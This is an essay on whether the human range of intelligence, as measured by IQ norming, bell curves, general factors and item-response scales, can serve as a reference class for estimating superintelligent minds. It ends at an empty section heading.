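# How far the human range of cognitive ability can serve as a reference class for superintelligent minds

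## What it means to reason from human minds to superintelligent ones

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Since none exists, anyone estimating how capable one could be has to reason from existing minds, and most people start with humans. Humans differ a good deal in how fast they learn, how much they remember and how hard a problem they can solve. The human range is the span from the least to the most able human on a stated task or scale. Estimates of how far above this range a superintelligence would sit depend on assumptions about measurement, the causes of intelligence and whether humans are typical of minds in general. Arguments on the subject often leave these assumptions unstated.

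### Superintelligence and the bell curve

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. The definitions in wide use today come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 1997 definition, quoted in an Alignment Forum entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* no longer refers to the best human brains and defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain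 of interest.

All of these definitions describe a superintelligence by comparing it with people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's reference entry *Superintelligent*, last revised in 2016, sorts machine performance within a domain into five grades. A subhuman machine does worse than most people, and a par-human one does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman machine beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, while a strongly superhuman one beats everybody by a significant margin. The top grade, optimal, means that nothing could do better, and it is the only grade defined without reference to people. Yudkowsky's example is tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence could not beat a competent human because perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. How far a machine can surpass the best human therefore depends on the domain, and in some domains it cannot do so at all.

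*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a more demanding definition, which compares artificial superintelligence with large organisations of humans instead of with the cleverest individual. It places superintelligence on a continuum from human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "Universal AI", a theoretical ideal of a general agent. Each definition sets only a minimum, so a mind that clearly beat every living scientist would qualify, and so would one as far beyond scientists as scientists are beyond mice. To say which to expect, people need a measure of how far a mind is from human ability, and they usually use the bell curve.

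The bell curve, or normal distribution, is a symmetrical distribution in which most cases lie near the average and ever fewer lie further out. Its shape is determined by the mean and the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread around the mean. About 68 percent of cases fall within one SD of the mean and about 95 percent within two. Only about one case in 740 lies more than three SDs above it. IQ is a test score based on a person's rank among people of the same age, placed on a curve with mean 100 and SD 15. An IQ of 130 is two SDs above the mean, and on the curve about one person in 44 scores higher. The same arithmetic extends beyond the human range and places an IQ of 250 ten SDs above the mean, but it doesn't establish whether any mind could correspond to that score.

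### The reference class problem

A reference class is a group of cases used to reason about a new one. An insurer can quote a premium for a driver it has never met because it knows how often drivers of the same age, in the same town, with a similar car, have had accidents. But every case belongs to many classes, and different classes can lead to different predictions.

The logician John Venn set this out in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866. He imagined that nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira are worse off for it, and that nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who move there are better off. Both figures could be true, yet a doctor advising an Englishman with tuberculosis would tell him to stay home based on the first and to go based on the second. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who discussed this difficulty in the twentieth century as the problem of the reference class,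 advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In Venn's example, that would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, if there were enough of them to count. His advice doesn't help when the narrowest class is empty, as it always is for a mind unlike any before it.

Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects both accounts that define probability as a frequency within a class and versions of the other main accounts, including those on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. Hájek's partial remedy is to treat every probability as conditional on a stated description of the case. On that view the two Madeira figures never conflicted, since each is correct relative to its own description. But the doctor still has to choose one to act on, and Hájek conceded that this practical problem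 remains. A more recent reply, *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, finds that statistical methods can reduce the problem for forecasters who make a great many individual predictions at once, as a hospital does when it scores thousands of patients. Those methods cannot solve it for a single case taken alone, which is what the first superintelligence would be.

Consider, then, some future AI system that its makers expect to be superintelligent.

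If we class an AI with humans, because it works on human problems and learned largely from human writing, the natural guess is that its abilities will fall somewhere near the human range. That guess changes if we class it with animal species instead, because one species emerged with abilities far beyond those of the others.

A superintelligent mind would be a machine, and nobody expects the performance of machines to level off where humans do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the computation used to train AI systems, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They also list achievements of current systems, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

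The widest reference class is all computable agents, meaning every agent that some program could implement. Nobody has a sample of these agents, so we can't estimate frequencies from the class, but we can prove theorems about it. Majumdar (2026) points out in *The Relativity of AGI* that no algorithm can be guaranteed to succeed on an unrestricted set of tasks, because a task can encode the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can do so correctly in every case. If a superintelligence is a program, this limit applies to it however intelligent it is, but the limit doesn't determine whether it would be slightly or vastly more capable than the best humans.

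Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) shows how widely estimates from different reference classes can vary, though it estimates something else, the probability that superhuman AGI causes human extinction within fifty years. Freitas-Groff collected frequencies for several classes and averaged them within each. Treating the arrival of AGI as the arrival of a newly capable species gave 6.7 percent, based on estimates of how often such a species drives others extinct. Past inventions that had looked threatening gave 3.9 percent, the incident record of current AI systems about 0.07 percent, and known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovas, about 0.005 percent. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and the weights rest on personal judgment, so the individual figures deserve little trust, but it is harder to dismiss a more than thousandfold gap between the highest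 and lowest averages.

Critics call this sort of exchange "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other with the class it favours. Freitas-Groff finds the complaint informative but does not think it rules out using reference classes. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them at least shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. The same reply applies to questions about ability. A person who expects superintelligence to resemble a very gifted human is relying on the class of humans, and should give a reason for preferring it to the others.

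### Extrapolating, sampling and deferring

Three kinds of reason are on offer, and they support different inferences.

*Extrapolating* means using the differences in ability between people to estimate how far a superintelligence would exceed them. For example, someone might take the gap between an average student and an outstanding physicist and suppose that a superintelligence will be two or three such gaps above the physicist. This works only if ability can be measured in equal units that continue past the best human, and if whatever makes one person more capable than another could also make a mind more capable than any person.

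*Sampling* treats human minds as a typical draw from all minds. If they are, we should not expect human ability to be near the very bottom of the range, and minds far more capable than ours should be uncommon. The billions of people alive add little evidence because they share one ancestry and one kind of brain, so they count as little more than one draw. The inference works only if we came to observe human minds through something close to random selection from a class that also includes superintelligent minds.

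*Deferring* means keeping guesses about superintelligent minds close to the human range because it is the only well-studied case and guesses far from it look like speculation. A person can defer without believing that human minds are typical or that any scale extends beyond them. Deferring works only if ignorance about a new case is a reason to expect it to be close to familiar ones, and not just a reason to make a wider range of guesses.

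People easily run the three together in conversation. Someone might claim that a superintelligence will be to the best scientist roughly what the best scientist is to an ordinary person. They might defend this by saying that human differences are the only yardstick available, that there is no reason to think our species unusual, and that it would be presumptuous to predict anything stranger. These reasons support the same conclusion, but each needs its own evidence. A study of how IQ tests work could undermine the yardstick without affecting the claim that our species is typical. The reasons can also lead to different estimates. Extrapolating far enough from human differences leads to minds enormously above ours, while deferring to the same data keeps the estimate near the top of the human range.

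### Mediocrity and humility

Behind sampling and deferring stand two general principles with long histories outside this subject.

The principle of mediocrity is the presumption that what we observe, ourselves included, is typical of its kind unless there is evidence otherwise. It is often used in cosmology. Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, state it as a rule that observers should assume they are typical of any class they belong to until they learn something that counts against it. *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) illustrates the rule with a bet. A woman is in a group of people wearing hats and cannot see her own, but she knows that most of the hats are white, so she should bet that hers is white. If she then notices that most of the women have black hats, she should narrow the class to women and bet on black.

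So the presumption of typicality does not avoid the reference class problem. Garriga and Vilenkin mention the question of whether a class of intelligent observers should include chimpanzees, and they criticize a related rule, Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, for leaving the choice of class open. *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023), which asks how common life is in the universe, finds no obvious class that fits our situation in general and recommends defining the class separately for each problem. Applying mediocrity to intelligence means presuming that human minds are typical of minds, which requires deciding which minds count.

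Epistemic humility means claiming only what one's evidence and abilities can support, and allowing for the chance that one is wrong. In forecasting, it often takes the form of the outside view, which means predicting from how similar past cases turned out. One can accept the presumption of mediocrity without epistemic humility, or the reverse, because mediocrity concerns where humans stand among other things, while humility concerns how firmly a person should hold any view, including that presumption.

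### Which humans?

A recent objection to the starting point of these inferences is that "human level" does not refer to a single standard. Majumdar argues that people vary too much in their abilities, cultures, upbringing, schooling and access to tools for "performs at the level of a human" to have a definite meaning. There is also no agreed list of tasks or method for combining the results. Majumdar adds that even a fixed baseline would not capture generality, because human competence is suited to a narrow range of circumstances. For example, people fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine. Majumdar concludes that the phrase expresses a sociological comparison and cannot define anything. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Bostrom's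 book, had already asked whether a human-level machine must match people at any price or at the price of a human worker.

Researchers who build tests have to decide which people to compare AI with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks as the AI under the same conditions and with the same tools, on the grounds that real-world work requires abilities that mature in adulthood and improve with schooling. This is sensible, but it leaves out every adult who did not finish school. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) observe that AI researchers often compare their systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers. Romero and colleagues still want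 humans as the reference, provided that the scale refers to the whole world's population.

This objection applies only partly to the definition of superintelligence. A mind that far surpasses everyone surpasses the average adult, the graduate student and the Nobel laureate alike, so it hardly matters which of them one picks. Tools and teamwork still matter, since a physicist with a computer and forty colleagues is harder to surpass than the same physicist alone, and the DeepMind definition in terms of large organisations takes account of that. The objection is more serious for extrapolation, which needs a scale, because the choice of people determines the spread of scores as well as the average. Adults who finished school will usually vary less on a school-like test than adults in general, so one SD among them covers a smaller difference in performance. The same machine test result can therefore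 be a different number of SDs above the mean, depending on the comparison group.

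## How the bell curve of intelligence is made, and what happens when it is extended

IQ scores closely follow a bell curve, largely because test makers convert people's results to fit one, whatever the shape of the raw results. This close fit makes standard deviations seem a natural way to describe differences in intelligence.

### From a raw score to an IQ

An intelligence test first gives a raw score, such as the number of correct answers or the seconds needed to finish a task. A raw score of 41 out of 60 means little until we know how other people did. Test makers therefore give the test to a norm sample, a large group that represents the population, and compare later test-takers with it. Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019) point out in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests* that children need to be compared with others of about the same age, because raw scores rise quickly during childhood.

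The test makers rank the raw scores within each age group and turn each rank into a proportion p, the share of the group that scored lower. They then find the point on a standard normal curve that has the same proportion of the curve's area to its left. This point, written Φ⁻¹(p), is a number of SDs above or below the mean, and the last step puts it on the familiar scale:

IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

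Suppose 1,000 people aged 35 to 39 take a test with 60 questions. Someone with 41 correct answers scores higher than 84.1 percent of them, which is 1 standard deviation above the mean (Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1), or an IQ of 115. Someone with 52 correct answers scores higher than 97.7 percent, which is 2 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 130. Now suppose the test makers replace some easy questions with very hard ones, and the two scores drop to 30 and 33 while everyone keeps the same rank. Both IQs stay the same, so the two people are still 15 IQ points apart, although the gap in correct answers has shrunk from 11 to 3.

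The conversion uses only the order of the scores, so a lopsided, flat or two-humped distribution of raw scores becomes a bell curve, apart from some roughness where people tie. *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment* describes these steps for a battery of online tests, using five-year age groups. It cites the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a leading IQ test, as another that relies on them.

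Some tests are built on the assumption that raw scores already follow the curve. For the 1981 edition of the Wechsler scale, Lenhard and colleagues report, the makers estimated the mean and SD of the raw scores at each age and assumed that the scores were normally distributed around that mean. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, separates conversions that preserve the shape of the raw score distribution from those that are "distribution shape-enforcing", such as the one based on ranks. Neither method discovered the bell curve by measuring intelligence, since the 1981 method assumed a normal distribution, perhaps wrongly, and the rank method produces one by arithmetic.

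### The shape without the conversion

Textbook chapters such as *Extremes of Intelligence* (2019) repeat the usual view that human intelligence is approximately normally distributed, with numbers falling sharply towards the extremes. Raw scores often don't fit this pattern. *The Unicorn, The Normal Curve, and Other Improbable Creatures* (Micceri, 1989) examined 440 sets of scores from achievement and psychological tests with large samples, and all of them departed significantly from a normal curve. Some had tails like those of a uniform distribution, which stops abruptly at either end, while others had tails like those of a double exponential, which thins out much more slowly than a bell curve. A large sample will reveal even a trivial departure from normality, so the variety of tails is more informative than the fact that all 440 sets departed from it.

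Extending the curve depends heavily on the shape of its tails. On a normal curve, about one person in 31,600 is more than four SDs above the mean. On a double exponential with the same mean and SD, it is about one in 570. Among 8.2 billion people, the top person would be about 6.3 SDs above the mean on the normal curve and about 15.7 on the double exponential. Raw scores cannot show which curve describes ability itself, because their distribution depends on the questions. A test with too many easy questions will bunch people near the top however their abilities are spread.

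The closest anyone has come to testing a whole population was in Scotland, where researchers set out to test every 11-year-old. They tested 87,498 children in 1932 and 70,805 in 1947, according to *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence*. With the mean set at 100, the most common score was about 105, and scores spread further below the mean than above it. One explanation is that the population combines a large group with ordinary variation and a small group in which genetic or environmental conditions have severely lowered scores.

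Some specialists in gifted education believe that very high scorers are also more common than the curve predicts. Warne, Godwin and Smith (2013) call this the "overabundance hypothesis" in *Are There More Gifted People Than Would Be Expected*. IQ scores are poor evidence for it. If a test maker ranks a representative sample and converts the ranks to scores on a bell curve, about one person in 740 will score above 145 by construction, so a surplus suggests that something is wrong with the norms, which may be old. Scottish children did substantially better in 1947 than in 1932, and the psychologist James Flynn later observed that successive generations kept doing better on the same tests. Norms from decades ago will therefore classify too many people as gifted.

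Norms are also least reliable at the extremes. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* shows that converting raw scores to standard scores can hide large differences among the lowest scorers. Between 43 and 83 percent of participants, depending on the subtest, got the lowest standard score available, and on one subtest any raw score from 0 to 24 gave that score.

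The size of the norm sample limits the highest IQ that ranking can give. A common rule assigns the person ranked r-th from the bottom in a group of n the proportion p = (r − ½)/n. The best of 200 children then gets p = 0.9975 and an IQ of 142, and the best of 1,000 gets p = 0.9995 and an IQ of 149, whether the runner-up was one question behind or thirty. To give higher scores, a test maker has to fit a function to the data and extend it. When Lenhard and colleagues compared ways of fitting such functions on simulated data, the results differed most for tests that were too easy or too hard and for people far from the average.

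### Following the curve past the last person

Someone who assumes a normal curve can continue the arithmetic without limit. These are the rarities it gives:

| IQ | SDs above the mean | People scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8.2 billion |
| 250 | 10 | 1 in 10²³ |
| 300 | 13.3 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1 in 10⁷⁸⁴ |

When z is large, the proportion of people more than z standard deviations above the mean is close to e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)). Because z is squared, doubling it raises the rarity to roughly the fourth power. Among the 8.2 billion people alive, the most intelligent should have an IQ of about 195. Including everyone who has ever lived, somewhat more than 100 billion people, would add only about six points. Reports of IQs well above 200 often come from an older formula that divided a child's mental age by actual age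 and multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old scored 200.

The figure of 1 in 10⁷⁸⁴ is the chance of finding an IQ of 1,000 by picking a person at random from a population that follows the curve. It doesn't prove that a mind with that IQ could never exist, because an engineer who builds a machine isn't picking from that population. Men, for example, average roughly 175 centimetres in height with an SD of about 7, which puts a five-metre giraffe some 46 SDs above the mean. Giraffes exist even though that height is rarer than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰ on the curve for men. Nor is the arithmetic evidence that something *can* exist, since it also gives a rarity for an animal ten kilometres tall, which would collapse under its own weight.

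We can measure the heights of a man and a giraffe with the same tape, but IQ has no unit that extends beyond the top-ranked person. If an AI outperforms every human on a test, then p, the share of people it beats, is 1, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, so it has no finite IQ. If we instead add the AI to the ranking as one more test-taker, it comes first among 8.2 billion and gets an IQ of about 195. It gets that score whether it narrowly beat the best human or solved problems that no human could follow.

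In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455, a number he made up for the argument. On the bell curve, such a score would be rarer than 1 in 10^38,000, but he argues that we would still have no idea what the AI could do. It might consist of special-purpose algorithms that answer test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else".

A high IQ in a person is informative because people who do well on IQ tests tend to do well at many other things. This pattern in people doesn't establish that the same is true of machines.

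### The general factor in people

People with better vocabularies also tend to have better memories, picture shapes better and work faster. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human cognitive tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists summarise such correlations with factor analysis, a search for a few underlying quantities that could account for them. The one that accounts for the most variation is called the general factor, or g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says g usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in test scores.

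If each of K tests has the same correlation r with every other, the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variance as possible, accounts for a share of (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With twelve tests and a correlation of 0.47, that share is 51 percent. It therefore largely reflects how strongly the tests correlate and doesn't explain why they do.

Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a single mental capacity that causes the correlations between test scores. The evidence for the regularity is strong, and values of g from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Researchers dispute whether the single capacity exists. Scores could correlate without one, either because each test draws on many small mental processes and different tests share some of them, or because abilities strengthen one another as a child develops.

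On either account, g describes differences within a population. Nobody could calculate it from a single mind, and a pattern among people need not hold for anything else. People with long arms usually have long legs, so a single number for size describes most people's limbs fairly well, but it describes a kangaroo's badly. Researchers have also found general factors within other species, including dogs, orangutans and deer, but a factor that ranks dogs against other dogs can't be used to rank a dog against a person.

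### The general factor in language models

There are now enough language models for researchers to study them as a population of test-takers. Their scores on different tests correlate even more strongly than people's do. In a sample of 591 models and 12 tests, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounts for about 66 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on 10 tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026 and found 79 percent for 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 tests. The same model at two effort settings counts as two configurations. Krakauer found 90 percent, but from only 19 models and five tests.

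These studies use somewhat different methods, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. Zhu notes that the number of factors depends as much on the rule chosen for keeping them as on the data, and mentions earlier work that extracted three factors from 29 models and eight from 60.

Part of the pattern arises because newer models usually beat older ones at everything, and larger models beat smaller ones, so a mixed collection will show strong correlations even if the skills have little to do with one another. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor is effectively a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Human populations have nothing equivalent to parameter count.

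Release dates also account for some of the general factor. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from the scores, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. A similar adjustment by Zhu lowered the first factor's share of the variance the tests have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though with so few models the data are also consistent with no drop. A strong general factor remained in both studies.

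The dominant factor may be getting weaker. Krakauer found that its share was 92 percent among seven models from the year up to March 2024 and 77 percent among seven from the following six months, and attributes the fall to laboratories specialising their models in different ways. But seven models is a very small sample, and Zhu's later data still have one dominant factor.

Krakauer also argues that models trade some skills for others. With the general factor removed, seven of the ten correlations among the five tests are negative, and the average is −0.24. Most of this is an artefact of removing the factor. All five tests weigh about equally in it, so the remaining scores must sum to nearly zero for each model. Five equally variable quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. However, competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science,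 and school arithmetic with short programming tasks, which suggests at least two narrower groups of skills.

A single number works well for comparing models with each other. Zhu held back four tests of professional or multi-step work, one at a time, and predicted the scores on each from the other tests. A simple average of the other tests accounted for 77 percent of the variance, and a three-factor version accounted for 81 percent.

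None of this puts models on the same scale as people. Questions that separate good models from poor ones may not separate people. Models may also fail at tasks that almost everyone can do, and the makers of human tests would have had no reason to include such tasks. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the models' scores reflect intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training.

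### Whether minds can be ranked at all

The writer Kevin Kelly takes the objection to a single scale furthest. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), he calls the idea of being "smarter than humans" meaningless, because intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it can't do most of what people do. Kelly expects AI systems to have similarly uneven abilities. Every design involves trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do each particular thing worse than a mind specialised for it.

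*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a blog post, objects to charts that place people and machines on one line. In its example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269, though it could write computer code and speak dozens of languages. No human has that combination of strengths and weaknesses.

The example did not hold for every model of the time. A commenter gave the same task to OpenAI's o3, and it succeeded. The author also had to correct a claim that Gemini could not finish a Pokémon game. A defender of the post replied that the argument never depended on particular failures. Even if AI eventually surpasses people broadly, a single line describes its progress poorly, because a system can match experts at one task while being useless at a closely related one. Another commenter expected AI to go from worse than humans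 at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, in which case the line would be accurate enough for its purpose.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by the standards of a species that is bad at it. He may be the best human player in history, but anyone can now easily write a program that plays far better. They also argue that people think of their own intelligence as general because they rarely notice the tasks that are beyond them.

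Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no actual brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They propose replacing the goal of general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform humans at anything important that humans do and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot.

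Their chess example is a problem for Kelly because a machine has clearly surpassed all humans at chess, and we can tell this from who wins, without any scale of general intelligence. We could make the same comparison for other tasks, such as proving theorems, diagnosing illnesses and negotiating. If a machine beat every human on each task, it would be ahead overall however we weighted the tasks. Decision theorists call this relation dominance. It requires a ranking on each task but no common unit across tasks.

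*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter essay, defends this reply with a parody called *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The parody argues that no machine could be larger than a human, because largeness might mean height, weight or volume, people differ in all three, and there is no accepted way to combine them. This conclusion is false, since a cargo ship is larger than a person, but the reasoning closely resembles Kelly's.

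Kelly's point about trade-offs is a better argument, since it would rule out dominance between minds with the same resources. But a machine can have far more memory and computing power than a brain, and can contain many specialised parts. Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem averages over all possible problems, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn, so it doesn't rule out one mind beating another at every problem anyone has a reason to solve.

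A mind can be superintelligent without complete dominance, which probably no real mind will achieve. Even humans don't completely dominate chimpanzees, which are probably better at judging which branch will hold their weight. According to the newsletter essay, such exceptions stop mattering at some point. People can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because people let them.

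Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who helped work out that argument, still disagrees with part of it. He expects even very skilled AI systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly stupid and harm their own interests. They could learn to avoid their weak points, much as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but he thinks a system that attempts something very big will run into some of them anyway. A list of one year's failures is poor evidence for his prediction that some weaknesses will last, because newer models often succeed where older ones failed.

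If a machine beats every person at every task, or nearly does, it makes sense to say that it surpasses all humans. Those results alone would rank the machine above people, but they would not determine how many standard deviations above people it stood.

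## Scales that try to run past the top of the human range

To measure how far a machine surpasses every person, we need a scale whose unit is still meaningful above the level of the best human. Researchers have proposed several such scales since the 1920s, which use different units and stop being meaningful at different points.

### Order, equal steps and a true zero

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by what their numbers mean. An ordinal scale gives only order, like finishing positions in a race, where second place might be a metre or a lap behind first. An interval scale also has equal steps. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, also has a true zero, so "twice as much"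 makes sense.

On an ordinal scale, any numbers that keep the order work equally well. We could give an average student a 1, a great physicist a 2 and a superintelligence a 3, but 1, 2 and 500 would give the same ranking, and so would 1, 99 and 100. The equal gaps in the first set therefore don't mean that the machine is as far above the physicist as the physicist is above the student, and we can't use such a scale to measure how far the machine is above us. IQ has equal steps only in the sense that test makers space people's ranks along a bell curve.

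A scale can also have well-defined units but measure something other than the ability of interest. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the example of a maths test on which one person scores 6 out of 10 and another scores 4. The first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50 percent better. Even a loose link between score and ability is enough to rank people, but the gaps between scores reflect the sizes of the gaps in ability only if the link is extremely tight, as it is between a sprinter's time over 100 metres and their speed.

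### Thurstone's zero and the logistic curve

In the 1920s, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone tried to measure intelligence on a scale with equal units and a true zero. He used the share of children at each age who passed each test question, and assumed that ability follows a normal curve within each age group and that a question is equally difficult at every age. The share of six-year-olds who pass a question then shows how far its difficulty is from the six-year-old average, in six-year-old SDs. The same calculation for seven-year-olds gives its distance from their average, in their SDs. With enough questions given to both groups, one can work out how their averages and spreads compare. The unit is the SD of whichever age group one chooses as the standard.

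Thurstone found that the spread of ability grew with the average, roughly along a straight line. In 1928 he extended the line down to the point where the spread would be zero, reasoning that where there is no intelligence there can be no differences in it. He took this point as the absolute zero of intelligence, and it fell a little before birth.

Suppose the average rises from 4 units at age six to 8 units at age ten, while the SD rises from 1 to 1.5. A straight line through these two points, with SD plotted against average, reaches zero SD at −4. The two averages are therefore 8 and 12 units above the true zero, which makes ten-year-olds 1.5 times as intelligent as six-year-olds. The ratio of the two SDs is also 1.5, and the two ratios must always agree because the line passes through the true zero. The claim that ten-year-olds are 1.5 times as intelligent therefore only restates the finding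 that their scores vary 1.5 times as much.

That finding depends on the method. Lewis notes that when psychologists combine tests for different ages into one scale, some methods make the spread of scores grow with age and others make it shrink, with little basis for choosing between them. If the spread shrinks with age, the line reaches zero above the oldest children, and the supposed zero of intelligence disappears. Thurstone's method also can't extend the scale past the top of the human range, because it can place a question only if some members of a group pass it and others fail.

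Item response theory, which many modern tests use, doesn't need a bell curve. In its simplest version, the chance of success depends on ability θ minus difficulty b:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and two more raise it to 88 percent. The size of the unit is set so that each one multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, for any person and any question. Chess ratings use the same equation with a different unit, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

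On this scale a machine that outperforms everyone on Earth can still have a finite ability, provided that it fails some questions. Measuring its distance from people is harder. If no human solves the hard questions, human results can't determine how hard they are, and if the machine solves all the easier ones, its results on those can't set an upper limit on its ability. Weaker machines could fill the gap by failing some questions that people solve and solving some that people can't. The distance from human to machine would then be the sum of many steps, each with its own error. Each step would also be valid only if whatever makes a question hard for one test-taker makes it hard for the next.

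Real questions differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones, so most versions multiply θ − b by a slope for each question. One unit of ability then raises the odds by different amounts on different questions, so the scale no longer has a simple unit. Lewis argues that even where the simple version fits, its unit applies to answering questions and not to the ability behind the answers. Chess engines never lose to people, so they would count as thousands or millions of times stronger than people if strength were measured by the odds of winning. Lewis is reluctant to call them that much better at chess, because they win mostly by never making a clear mistake.

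### Counting the people who succeed

Romero and colleagues, whose plan for a scale covering the whole world's population came up earlier, define the level of a task by how few people can do it. If a share p of humanity succeeds, the level is

L = −log_B(p)

Each step up the scale is a B-fold drop in the number of people who can do a task. If B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. An AI system gets a level for each ability, based on which tasks it can do.

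Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate p. They took text-only questions from five collections, including the school surveys PISA and TIMSS and a set of open reasoning tests called ICAR. A language model used written rubrics to rate each question's demands on 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, from 0 to 5. Language models also estimated the whole world's success rate on each question, given the question, the test-takers' success rate and a description of the test-takers. Romero and colleagues prompted them to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, language and several other differences.

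The researchers checked this step on cases where they knew the answer by asking models to predict a whole sample's success rate from that of a subgroup, such as the women or the younger participants. On ICAR, the predictions had an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points, and their correlation with the true rates was above 0.92. On TIMSS, which mixes more subjects and countries, the average error was 12 to 16 points and the correlation was about 0.5 to 0.7.

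The subgroups' unadjusted success rates already correlated at about 0.83 with those of the full TIMSS sample, so the model's adjustment seems to have made the TIMSS predictions worse. On ICAR, it roughly halved the error. In both cases, the task was to predict a sample from one of its own subgroups, which is much easier than predicting all of humanity from a sample of schoolchildren.

Romero and colleagues then compared the rubric levels with the estimated success rates to find how many times rarer success becomes with each step up a rubric. This factor, the base, was about 32 for volume (the amount of material a task involves), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension, rather than 10 for every ability. One more level of comprehension therefore hardly changes the success rate. A base near 1 also makes the formula useless. With a base of 1.05, a question that half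 of humanity can answer would be at level 14, and with a base of exactly 1 the formula divides by zero.

The scale sets a task's level by the share p of people who can do it, so it cannot rank tasks that are beyond every living person. All such tasks have p = 0 and an infinite level. One person in 8.2 billion is a share of about 10^(−9.9), so the highest finite level is about 9.9 with a base of 10, 6.6 with a base of 32, and 14 with a base of 5. Level 12 on the base-10 scale would mean one success in a trillion people, or one person on about 120 Earths, which no survey could confirm. The rubrics could describe harder and harder tasks, but the people who wrote them would then be setting the levels by judgment.

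Romero and colleagues defend a human standard by comparing it to a unit of length based on the average human foot, which can measure other objects. The foot works for a giraffe because we can lay foot-lengths end to end, but we can't do this with shares of a population, and once the share is zero there is nothing left to divide. The researchers also treat the levels as a ratio scale, but level 0 is a task that everyone can do, which can still take a good deal of ability.

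### Fifty IQ points for ten times the compute

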